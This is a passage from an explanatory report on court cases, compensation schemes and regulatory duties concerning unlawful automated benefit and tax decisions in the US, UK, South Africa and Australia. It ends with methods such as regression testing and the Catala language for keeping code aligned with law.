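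The Idaho judgment went further, because the judge examined the tool itself. An assessor scored each person's needs on a form, then typed the scores into a program that set a budget. Brown and colleagues report that the state had built the program from a small, unrepresentative data set and had not updated it every year, although it knew costs changed. The judge also found a "high likelihood of human error" in copying so much data by hand. People could not see the whole form or all their results. They could get a higher budget only if managers thought their "health and safety" required it, and the state had not defined that phrase.

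Under the US Constitution, a benefit that a statute entitles someone to is property, and the state may not take it away arbitrarily or without giving that person a fair chance to object. The case covered more than 4,000 people. The ruling made the quality of the tool's data a constitutional question but did not set a standard for how accurate a tool has to be. A state could still set budgets with a formula if it used better data and showed people their scores.

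Federal law required Tennessee's Medicaid agency to consider every way a person could qualify, such as low income, disability or pregnancy, before ending their coverage. Judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the agency's system, which Deloitte and other contractors had built for more than $400 million, did not do this reliably. The agency had also refused hearings to people who, in its view, had not raised a valid dispute about the facts. This made errors harder to correct, because someone the system had put in the wrong household might not know which fact to dispute.

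### Two wages in one month

Software can also follow a regulation correctly and still produce an unlawful result, as it did in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case. Universal Credit falls as earnings rise. The department assesses each claimant over monthly periods that begin on the date of the claim, and the regulations base earnings on "the actual amounts received in that period".

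The four claimants were single mothers whose paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods. When a payday fell on a weekend, the employer paid early, and the software counted two wage payments in one period and none in the next. Claimants with children can earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before their benefit falls. The allowance went unused in a period without wages.

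Suppose a woman earns £800 a month. Her full award is £1,000, and her work allowance is £292, the 2020 figure for a parent who gets help with rent. She loses 63 pence of benefit for each pound she earns above the allowance.

| | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in the first period | 0.63 × (800 − 292) = £320.04 | 0.63 × (1,600 − 292) = £824.04 |
| Deduction in the second period | £320.04 | £0 |
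| Total | £640.08 | £824.04 |

The early payday costs her £183.96, or 63 per cent of one allowance. In 2018 a claimant paid on the last day of each month could have had four periods without wages. The allowance was then £192, so the claimant would have lost about £484 that year. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, estimated her loss at about £500.

The changing payments caused further harm. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used food banks. Claire Woods needed an NHS job for her intended career, but she worked as a secretary and waitress instead because the NHS paid on the wrong day.

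In 2019, a lower court ruled that the department was applying the wrong legal test and had to adjust earnings that did not belong to the period. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that Parliament had meant a computer to calculate the awards, whereas the lower court's reading would require officials to work out which period each bonus or late payment belonged to. The software was therefore applying the regulation correctly.

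The claimants won on irrationality. A decision is irrational if it lies outside the range of reasonable decisions, or if the reasoning behind it is seriously flawed. The judges concentrated on the first ground and asked whether a reasonable minister could have refused to make an exception for these claimants.

To justify the refusal, the department's witness said that the calculator would need rebuilding, at a cost of at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. One correction for each of the 85,000 people who may have been affected would have taken 127,500 hours, or a year's work for about 80 staff. The department also argued that a benefit for millions of people needs clear rules, which always produce some hard cases.

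Rose accepted the need for clear rules but not that it prevented this exception. The dates of weekend paydays are known years in advance, so a program could recognise two similar wages and move one. The regulations already contained detailed exceptions for other problems, and the software handled those. The existing rule also discouraged people from taking jobs, although the benefit was meant to encourage work. The documents did not show that anyone had raised the problem with the minister when the scheme was designed.

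The court declared that this way of calculating earnings was irrational and unlawful for such claimants, and left the minister to choose a solution. The department amended the regulations from 16 November 2020, but only for later assessment periods. It then argued that the declaration did not help anyone else who had lost money before that date.

A hospital records assistant tested that argument in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023). The department had awarded her nothing for four periods in 2020 because she was paid twice in each. It accepted that her case matched Johnson's but argued that the old regulations still applied. The tribunal held that the department had to act in line with the declaration, and cancelled all four decisions. It could not write a replacement rule, so it sent the case back for the department to decide lawfully.

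Even after *Johnson*, software can treat someone oddly without being unlawful. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), a woman worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which would have exempted her from a cap on her benefits if she had been paid monthly. Her employer paid her every four weeks, so most assessment periods contained pay for only 64 hours, below the threshold of about 69. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could reasonably keep the monthly test. As in *Johnson*, her difficulty was predictable and had nothing to do with how much she worked, so it is hard to say exactly where irrationality begins.

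### Deposits that were not income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on. It paid R370 a month by the time the case came to court. Applicants could not have more than R624 a month in "income or financial support", but the regulations did not define those words. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and counted every deposit toward this limit, whatever it was for.

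Suppose a man earns R400 a month from regular work, and a neighbour pays R300 into his account for him to pass on to her son.

| | Bank check | Income as the High Court defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | R400 | R400 |
| Neighbour's money | R300 | R0 |
| Total | R700 | R400 |
| Result | Refuse | Grant |

The software also searched government databases, which could still list people as employed or as students after their circumstances had changed. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check prevailed. People could apply only online and could not submit new evidence when they appealed.

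Judge Leonard Twala held in January 2025 that income meant regular money from work, business or investments, and that financial support meant regular money a person had a legal right to receive. On that reading, the software had applied the wrong test. But the regulations authorised the bank and database checks, so Twala also had to decide whether the regulations were valid. He held that the checks were unreasonable and violated the constitutional right to social assistance.

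Twala did not object to the government collecting information about other money. The campaigners had also challenged two questions on the application form, one of which asked about gifts and donations. He upheld both because officials, unlike the bank check, could leave a gift out of the calculation after asking about it.

The National Treasury argued that no other method could verify incomes as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needed protection from fraud. Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was large but concluded that the government had kept the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The social security agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports, which is good evidence that it knew about the errors. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but this is weaker evidence about the software because the government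 also lowered the income limit that April.

The order added a right to apply at the agency's offices and wrote the two definitions into the law. It struck down both automated checks and the ban on new evidence in appeals. It also declared the R624 limit and the R370 payment invalid, and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them. Twala did not set new amounts because he thought budgets were a matter for the government.

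The High Court's ruling is not final. Twala allowed the government to appeal in March 2025, saying the case was complex and serious enough to deserve the higher court's attention (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners told the court that the databases wrongly excluded 33 per cent of people and that the government rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The government warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. One judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). As of 25 November, the court had not given judgment. If it decides that income includes every deposit, the bank check will have applied the right test, though the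 court could still find the check unreasonable.

*Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Twala's reasoning supports this. He objected that the checks counted every deposit and that there was no way to correct them. An official who counted every deposit by hand would also have broken the law.

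### Is a computer's letter a decision?

A court can review a decision only if one has been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australian judges disagreed about whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision.

Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 a tax officer typed details into a program that produced letters from a template, and sent the result without checking it. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000 if Pintarich paid by the end of January, and said this included the interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and it demanded more interest.

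Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, such as a letter. The officer had never concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so there was no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal concept of a decision has to keep up with technology, since software can now make all or part of a decision without human thought. A person who receives an official letter cannot know what the officer was thinking, and should be able to rely on what it says.

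The majority were reasonably concerned that a fault in a letter template could cancel large debts that no official had agreed to cancel. But their test puts the risk of the agency's mistake on the person who trusted the letter. It also works poorly for systems that operate without an officer. If the city's software refuses a claim by itself, nobody has reached a conclusion, so the city might argue that there is nothing to review. The claimant could reply that the city has no decision to rely on either, and must still decide the claim.

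The ruling is weak authority on fully automated systems because the majority called the facts unusual and an officer was supposed to make the decision. Some Australian statutes, including welfare law, avoid the question by treating a program's output as the decision of a named official. This gives a computer authority to cancel a welfare payment, but it does not meet the requirement for judgement that has been part of the law on cancellations since 2022.

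### What courts cannot easily reach

A court decides only the case in front of it, even when a software fault affects everyone with the same facts. The order in *Amato* covered one person's debt from Australia's Robodebt scheme. The British records assistant won 32 months after *Johnson*, although the department agreed the two cases were alike. Claimants in England must also apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest, but a fault can stay hidden for years.

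On the other hand, a judgment may change practice more reliably when software makes the decisions. *A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder* (Hall, 2022) argues that older research on the limited influence of courts studied officials who decided cases by hand, and that automation could change how rulings affect practice. A program needs to be corrected only once, while thousands of officers would each have to learn of a ruling and change their habits. Hall leaves open whether this makes courts more effective in practice.

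Many challenges end before a judge rules. Hall gives two examples from 2020. The Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green after campaigners sued. England's exam regulator abandoned an algorithm for setting school grades after a public outcry. A student's lawyers had been preparing to argue, among other things, that the regulator had exceeded its powers and broken its own published policy. Both outcomes helped the people affected but left no ruling that others could use.

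Secrecy makes every ground harder to prove. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, count at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used, many of which outsiders do not understand well. A claimant may see that the result is wrong but not whether the software ignored a fact or applied the wrong test. A duty of candour requires British public bodies to give the court a full and honest account of how they reached a decision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose adding software audits to that duty. Without an audit, a department could give an honest account and still be wrong about its own code, as Australian officials were about their compliance software. Getting the code can also take years, as it did for the campaigners who sued over BOSCO in Spain.

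Judges are also reluctant to overrule government on questions of money and design. This reluctance is reasonable, because voters can remove a minister but not a judge, and courts rarely know what else a change would affect. As a result, a successful claimant often gets a declaration or an order to produce a plan, and then has to wait for the agency to act.

A court ruling can come after the need for it has passed. The South African campaigners went to court in July 2023 and were still waiting for the appeal ruling in November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant at that time, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The case was also delaying a permanent replacement for the grant, because the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment. In the United States, Brown and colleagues found that relief in benefit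 cases is almost always late and sometimes temporary.

### Private organisations

Ultra vires review, in which a court decides whether a body acted outside its powers, generally covers public bodies and others that carry out public functions. An airline or a bank does not need a statute's permission for each decision, so a customer has to show that the company broke a contract, misled them or violated a specific law. Air Canada, for example, had to pay a passenger for carelessly giving false information about fares through its chatbot.

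Published terms usually matter most. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract with the trader who had profited.

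Terms that give a company discretion still offer customers some protection, though less. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer disappeared from a ship, and his employer refused to pay a death benefit because it believed that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held that an employer with the power to decide such a question under a contract must do so rationally, and that BP had not. The judges borrowed the test from judicial review. If a contract leaves claim decisions to the insurer, a customer may have a similar argument when the insurer's software rejects a claim without taking the medical evidence into account.

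Consumer law can help customers when the contract does not. American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, so a shop that promises refunds within 30 days but uses software that refuses them after 14 may face action from a regulator as well as claims from its customers. But if the 30 days appear only in a staff manual, customers usually have no claim. The shop can also shorten the period for future sales by rewriting its terms, without consulting anyone.

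## How are departures corrected and prevented?

When a court rules against one refusal, the agency still has to deal with everyone else affected by the same fault and keep the fault from coming back with the next amendment.

### Six steps after a fault

Suppose the city learns that its software counts rent rebates as income and closes cases before an officer can read the hardship claims. It should take these steps:

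1. Stop the decisions. The city holds back every refusal that the faults could affect but goes on paying successful claims. A programmer has to disable the automatic refusal.
2. Find everyone affected. The city runs old claims through a corrected program and looks for different results. This finds the rebate cases. For the hardship cases, it has to list everyone over the limit who reported hardship, whatever the result.
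3. Decide the cases again, under the rules that applied at the time. Software can recalculate the rebate cases, but an officer has to read the hardship claims.
4. Repay the missing allowance and compensate people for other losses, such as late fees.
5. Repair the code, along with any form or manual that contains the same mistake.
6. Test the repaired system before restarting it, using the cases that went wrong as well as ordinary ones.

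The city can start repairing the program while officers are still deciding old cases, but it should keep a copy of the faulty version. If a programmer overwrites that version, nobody can show exactly what it did to a particular claimant. Even with a copy, the city will miss people who reported no hardship because the form had no space for it, so it also has to invite claims.

### Deciding each case or paying everyone

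Each rebate case has one correct amount, so the city can correct all of them at once and still pay each person exactly what they are owed. The hardship cases are harder to correct because nobody knows what an officer would have decided. The city can either reconstruct each decision or pay everyone as if an officer had agreed to a waiver.

Let N be the number of people, A the average amount at stake, q the share who would have received the money after a lawful decision, and c the cost of reviewing one case. Reviewing every case and paying only those entitled costs N(qA + c), while paying everyone without review costs NA. Review is therefore cheaper only if c is less than (1 − q)A.

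This counts only public money. Case-by-case review also makes claimants wait and find old documents, and a reviewer may wrongly reject them. A flat payment, however, gives money to people who lost nothing and may be too small for someone who lost a home.

### Australia's first round of compensation

After its software cancelled 964 people's payments without the judgement the law required, Australia's employment department (DEWR) chose to review each case individually. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on these cancellations, found this approach neither fair nor reasonable.

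| Date | What affected people were told or paid |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Nothing, although the department's secretary pauses the cancellations |
| 7 February 2025 | A letter still warns that another missed task may lead to cancellation |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary announces the pause in public |
| 5 June 2025 | The department starts writing to the 964 people |
| 1 December 2025 | 604 people have received a total of A$872,963.80 |

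The department compensated only people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. It relied on a government scheme that covers only actual losses caused by poor administration. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, at an average of about A$1,438 each. It had not done so for the other 313, of whom 54 had sent more information for a second review.

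The department's reasoning has some merit. If an officer would have cancelled someone's payment anyway, the missing judgement made no difference to the outcome, which is roughly why the detainees in *Lumba* received only nominal damages. But reviewers in 2025 were trying to work out what an officer would have decided up to three years earlier, from files that nobody had compiled for that purpose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the actual cancellation was still unlawful even if a lawful one had been possible, and that it could seriously affect a person's ability to pay for basic necessities.

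Paying the remaining 313 people the same average would have cost about A$450,000. By the formula above, reviewing cases saved public money only if it cost less than about A$467 per person, including the letters and second reviews. That is about one day's pay for an official earning A$100,000 a year.

The letters made the process harder. The first did not include the date or reason the department had cancelled the payment, so people could not easily know what evidence to look for. The letter approving compensation left out the amount. Anyone with further losses, such as interest on a loan taken out to cover the missing weeks, had to make a separate claim. About a quarter of the 964 people had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or serious difficulty with reading.

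First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Repairing the cancellation step will not close this gap, because the software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached a third failure without an excuse. The gap must have arisen earlier, in who received penalties and whose excuses officers accepted.

### A larger round of compensation

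In December 2025 the government announced money for safeguards and further compensation. The Point (2026) reports a total of A$44 million, most of it for human decision-makers. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), these decision-makers will consider matters such as the risk of homelessness and domestic violence before they reduce or cancel a payment.

The compensation covers other cancellations under the same framework. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes two groups. Some people lost payments after they refused or left a job, in decisions that may have been made without proper discretion. Others lost payments because they had not got back in touch with employment services within four weeks, and a software fault generally applied those cancellations too early. Cancellations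 in the second group date back to December 2020.

The department changed its process after the Ombudsman's criticism, though not on every point.

| Problem in the first round | Process from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Letters did not identify the cancellation | The department promises to state what it was for and when it happened |
| Further losses needed a separate claim | People can claim all their losses at once |
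| People had to find old records | A written statement is usually enough for the missing payments and up to A$250 of other losses |
| Compensation left out stress and trauma | Stress or anxiety unrelated to a compensated injury still does not count |

The first two changes come from DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, and they are clear improvements. But people still have to apply. The department emails those it thinks most likely to qualify, and those who don't respond receive nothing. If 60 per cent of 50,000 people replied to such an invitation, 20,000 would miss out, probably including many who had changed their address or who struggle with forms. An automatic payment would reach more of them, although the department would have to guess at losses it has no record of.

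The government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). In Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The two numbers probably count different groups, since the department invites only people whose records suggest a loss. Someone who had found a job by the time their payment was cancelled may be counted only in the larger number.

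### Restarting before everyone agrees it is safe

On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations for people who fail to reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. Duggan, the department's secretary, had made the restart conditional on system tests and better guidance. Penalties that need more human judgement remain paused. In June, Duggan told a Senate committee that these would take longer because they required bigger changes to software, procedures and training (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*).

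Five organisations in the department's own reference group opposed the restart. In a joint statement published by the Antipoverty Centre, they said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. Before the pause, the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was about to restart. The organisations also objected to phone waits of more than three hours for people disputing a penalty.

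The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that the software can cancel these payments without human oversight. Whether that is lawful depends on whether the statute leaves anything to decide once the four weeks have passed, and the department got this kind of question wrong in 2022. Publishing the test cases and the legal advice behind them would let outsiders check.

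### Changing the law to fit the decisions

A legislature can also remove a departure by changing the policy retrospectively. In the notation used earlier, the system's decision, S(x), stays the same, but the legislature adds it to P(x), the set of decisions that the policy allowed.

Australia did this in 2025 for income apportionment, a method officials had used to calculate benefits since the early 1990s. A worker's pay period often overlapped two of the welfare agency's benefit fortnights. The law required officials to count income in the fortnight when the person first earned or received it, but officials spread the pay across both. Robodebt averaged income over much longer periods, whereas apportionment usually started from a payslip.

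Suppose a woman's payslip covers two weeks that fall in different benefit fortnights, but she worked only in the first week. As in the simplified Robodebt example earlier, her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200.

| | She earned A$1,000 | She earned A$2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit under the law | 200 + 600 = A$800 | 0 + 600 = A$600 |
| Benefit under apportionment | 450 + 450 = A$900 | 200 + 200 = A$400 |
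| Effect of apportionment | A$100 too much | A$200 too little |

Income apportionment could help or harm the same person, depending on what she earned. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) calls past use of the method generally unlawful. This could affect about 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and held by around 3 million people. Officials stopped using the method in December 2020, when a simpler law took effect.

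The government introduced a bill in September 2025 that became law later that year. According to the social services department, DSS, the Act validates apportionment and the resulting debts for the period from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020. Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) lists other measures that help debtors. The Act lets officials waive more debts in special circumstances and sets a standard A$250 threshold for waiving small ones.

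The bill's supporters had a practical case. Mascarenhas, a government member of parliament, argued in the speech *Strengthening Australia's social safety net* that the bill respected assessments officials had made in good faith and set out lawful methods for future decisions. If each debt took an hour, recalculating 5.5 million of them would take about 3,400 staff a full year, and many of the payslips from the 1990s must be gone. Recalculation would also have raised some people's debts, including that of the woman who earned A$1,000, who would owe another A$100.

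One argument against validation is that it cancels people's valid claims. The woman who earned A$2,000 was due another A$200 under the law at the time, and parliament took that claim away decades later because the government had broken its own rules. A second is that an agency has less reason to look for its mistakes if it expects parliament to validate them.

Compensation answers part of this objection. In *Millions of Australians to receive compensation over unlawful Centrelink debt calculation*, Huang reports a A$300 million package with payments of up to A$600 each. Split equally among all 3 million people, the package would pay A$100 each. That could be more than some of them lost, but even the maximum payment would cover only a fifth of an unlawful debt of A$3,000.

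Parliament could have taken a middle course by barring the government from increasing any old debt while leaving people free to challenge debts they could prove were too high. This would have protected those who gained from the mistake without taking anything from those who lost. Officials would still have had to recalculate every challenged debt, perhaps hundreds of thousands, but not all 5.5 million.

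Validation is much harder to defend when the agency can identify the people affected and the sums are small, as with the unlawful cancellations that affected 964 people. It also can't replace a judgement that nobody made. Even if Parliament had declared those cancellations valid, nobody would have considered the case of the person who turned up late for an appointment.

### Testing every amendment

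Preventing departures starts with traceability, which means recording the link from each business rule to its legal source. If the city keeps these links, a clerk can look up an amended section and list every rule, form and letter that depends on it. The Australian department could not do this in 2022. Duggan says the department is now mapping and testing the processes that affect payments, and is working with Services Australia on a protocol that sets out who must consult whom when the law changes.

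To check whether a programmer has changed the affected rules correctly, the city needs regression tests, which are stored cases that it reruns after every change. A list of those rules doesn't show this. Suppose the council raises the income limit from 1,500 to 1,600 and changes "shall refuse" to "may refuse" for people above it.

| Stored claim | Correct result before | Correct result after |
|---|---|---|
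| Earns 1,400 and has a rebate of 200 | Grant | Grant |
| Earns 1,550 | Refuse | Grant |
| Earns 1,650 | Refuse | Send to an officer |

If the programmer updates the limit but misses the new wording, the software will still return "refuse" for the claim at 1,650 and the test will fail. But somebody first has to use the amended law to write the expected answers in the last column. If the city reruns its old tests with the old answers, unchanged software will pass and correctly updated software will fail.

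An amendment should therefore trigger the tests even when no one plans to change the code. A single test case with the expected answer "an officer decides whether to cancel" would have failed on the day the Australian amendment took effect. The lawyers would have had to write that answer, because the policy team did not think the law had changed in substance.

### Code that follows the statute

In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992), Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen argued that the structure of a legal program should closely match the structure of its source text, so that the program is easier to update when the law changes. If a section has one main rule and two exceptions, the code should have one block for that section, with the same rule and exceptions. When a legislature amends the section, the programmer knows which block to change.

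Programmers often merge rules that do similar things instead of following the text closely. If the city used one routine for every income test, it would write less code, but an amendment to one allowance could accidentally change the others. However, a program that follows the text closely also copies its repetition and poor organisation.

Ordinary programming languages have no natural way to express a general rule whose exceptions appear elsewhere in the statute. Catala, the language in which programmers write code beside the legal text, makes exceptions a basic feature. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) explains that Catala's whole design is a standard mathematical model of computation with this one feature added.

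A rule in Catala has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩, where each e is an exception, j is the condition of the main rule and c is its result. The program evaluates it as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, its result prevails.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and j is true, the result is c.
- If no exception applies and j is false, the rule gives no result.

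In the city's case, j is "income is over 1,500", c is "refuse", and the exception is "the claimant reports hardship, so send the case to an officer". The exception prevails wherever the programmer puts it in the file, so the order of the instructions could not cause the city's error, in which the program never reached the hardship check. If another exception required refusal for anyone with large savings, the two would conflict for a claimant with large savings and an eviction notice, and someone would have to ask a lawyer which comes first.

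Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko tested the language in *Catala* (2021) by coding the rules for French family benefits with the help of lawyers, and found a bug in the official implementation. This is good evidence that careful recoding can expose errors in a working public system. It is weaker evidence for the language itself, because lawyers and programmers who read a statute together line by line might have found the bug with any language. In Pennsylvania, researchers used an ordinary program to expose several errors on a benefits website.

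According to Grimmelmann, the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates bills with a program written in a language it designed in 1990. Researchers have been helping the authority move to a modern language that follows the tax code clause by clause.

These languages suit rules better than vague standards. Grimmelmann describes one, s(LAW), that handles ambiguity and discretion by returning several answers. For the woman facing eviction, it could return both "grant" and "refuse", which is the full set P(x), and the agency could then send the case to an officer. But a team that misreads "household" will write the mistake into any of these languages, and the code will look just as authoritative as correct code would.

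### Writing law for the computer

Denmark tries to prevent mistranslation by changing how it drafts laws. In 2018 all the parties in its parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and ministries now have to assess how a bill will work in practice, including its effects on public software. They follow seven principles, which include making rules simple and clear, allowing automated processing where suitable, and using the same concepts across authorities so that agencies can share data.

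If "income" means one thing for housing benefit and another for child care, two teams have to code two definitions and a claimant has to understand both. A shared definition removes a source of error without taking judgement away from officials. Early assessment also brings drafters and programmers together before the text is final. Australia's agencies could have done this in April 2021, but they settled the matter in a few emails and one meeting.

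Critics object more to replacing broad standards with measurable criteria, because a city can then reduce its departures by abandoning the policy's purpose. Suppose the council replaces "hardship" in its regulations with "at least three months of rent arrears". The software can now decide every case, and the city's procedural departures fall to zero. But the woman facing eviction has only two months of arrears, so the software refuses her, and she now has no legal complaint.

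Supporters can reply that discretion often fails to help the people it is meant for. Officers may be in a hurry or disagree about what hardship means, whereas a claimant can check a three-month rule. A council that votes for the rule in public is also more accountable than a ministry that hides a quota in its software. These arguments are strongest for common situations. The council could grant an automatic waiver at three months of arrears and keep an officer's discretion for everyone else, which would speed up clear cases and still allow for unusual ones. Denmark's principles permit this, since they do not require every law to allow full automation.

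### Duties in Canada, the EU and Australia

Some governments impose duties on whoever runs a decision system, whatever the law it applies.

| | Main duties | When they apply | Would they cover hand-coded rules like Australia's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Assess the impact before launch, publish the assessment, give notice and reasons, and monitor results | In force since 2019, with compliance required from April 2020 | Yes |
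| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight, and assess effects on rights | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission has proposed a delay | Probably not |
| Australia's Privacy Act, new duty | Describe in a privacy policy the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or help to make | 10 December 2026 | Yes, if the program uses personal information |

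Canada's directive addresses departures most directly. Federal agencies must consult their lawyers from the concept stage and monitor results to verify that the system complies with the programme's legislation. Systems with a greater potential impact face stricter requirements, and at the top two of four impact levels a person must make the final decision. However, the directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute, and it does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare programmes.

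The EU's AI Act has the force of law and covers public benefits and immigration, but its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would have covered Rotterdam's fraud model, but probably not Colorado's 900 wrong rules or Australia's automatic cancellations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for benefits and immigration systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under the original Act, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance.

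Australia's new privacy duty is narrower. Under it, people would learn that software helps to cancel payments, but not whether the software follows the law. The federal government has also moved to regulate automated decisions more broadly, with the Attorney-General leading the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

A stronger duty already exists for employment services. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the department's secretary to issue a framework of digital protections. The Ombudsman later had to recommend that the secretary comply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it restarted the two penalties in October.

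### How good is the evidence for prevention?

No published study appears to measure departures before and after an agency adopts any of these measures and compare the change with that at a similar agency that did not. The evidence is best for methods that find faults. Conventional code checks found every planted structural fault in one experiment, and independent recoding exposed real errors in France and Pennsylvania. These results matter because an agency that finds a fault before launch can prevent the harm, but they do not show how many faults remain.

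The evidence for clear specifications is more indirect. In the speed-limit experiment, a detailed specification made the programs more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Deloitte's review shows that Australia's compliance software had poor traceability and many faults. Haste and tight budgets could have caused both. If so, adding links between code and law would help less than the review suggests.

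Duties to assess and disclose have the weakest support. Agencies can ignore them, as the Dutch probation service did when it failed to assess its risk tool's effect on privacy. Even a completed assessment describes the system only as it was at the time, so it would have missed an amendment made two years later.

A government could test some of these measures fairly cheaply. When a large amendment is due, it could randomly assign half of the affected business rules to teams that must trace each rule and write new test cases from the law, and the other half to teams that work as usual. Lawyers who did not know which team had handled a rule could then check a sample of decisions for wrong results and missing steps.
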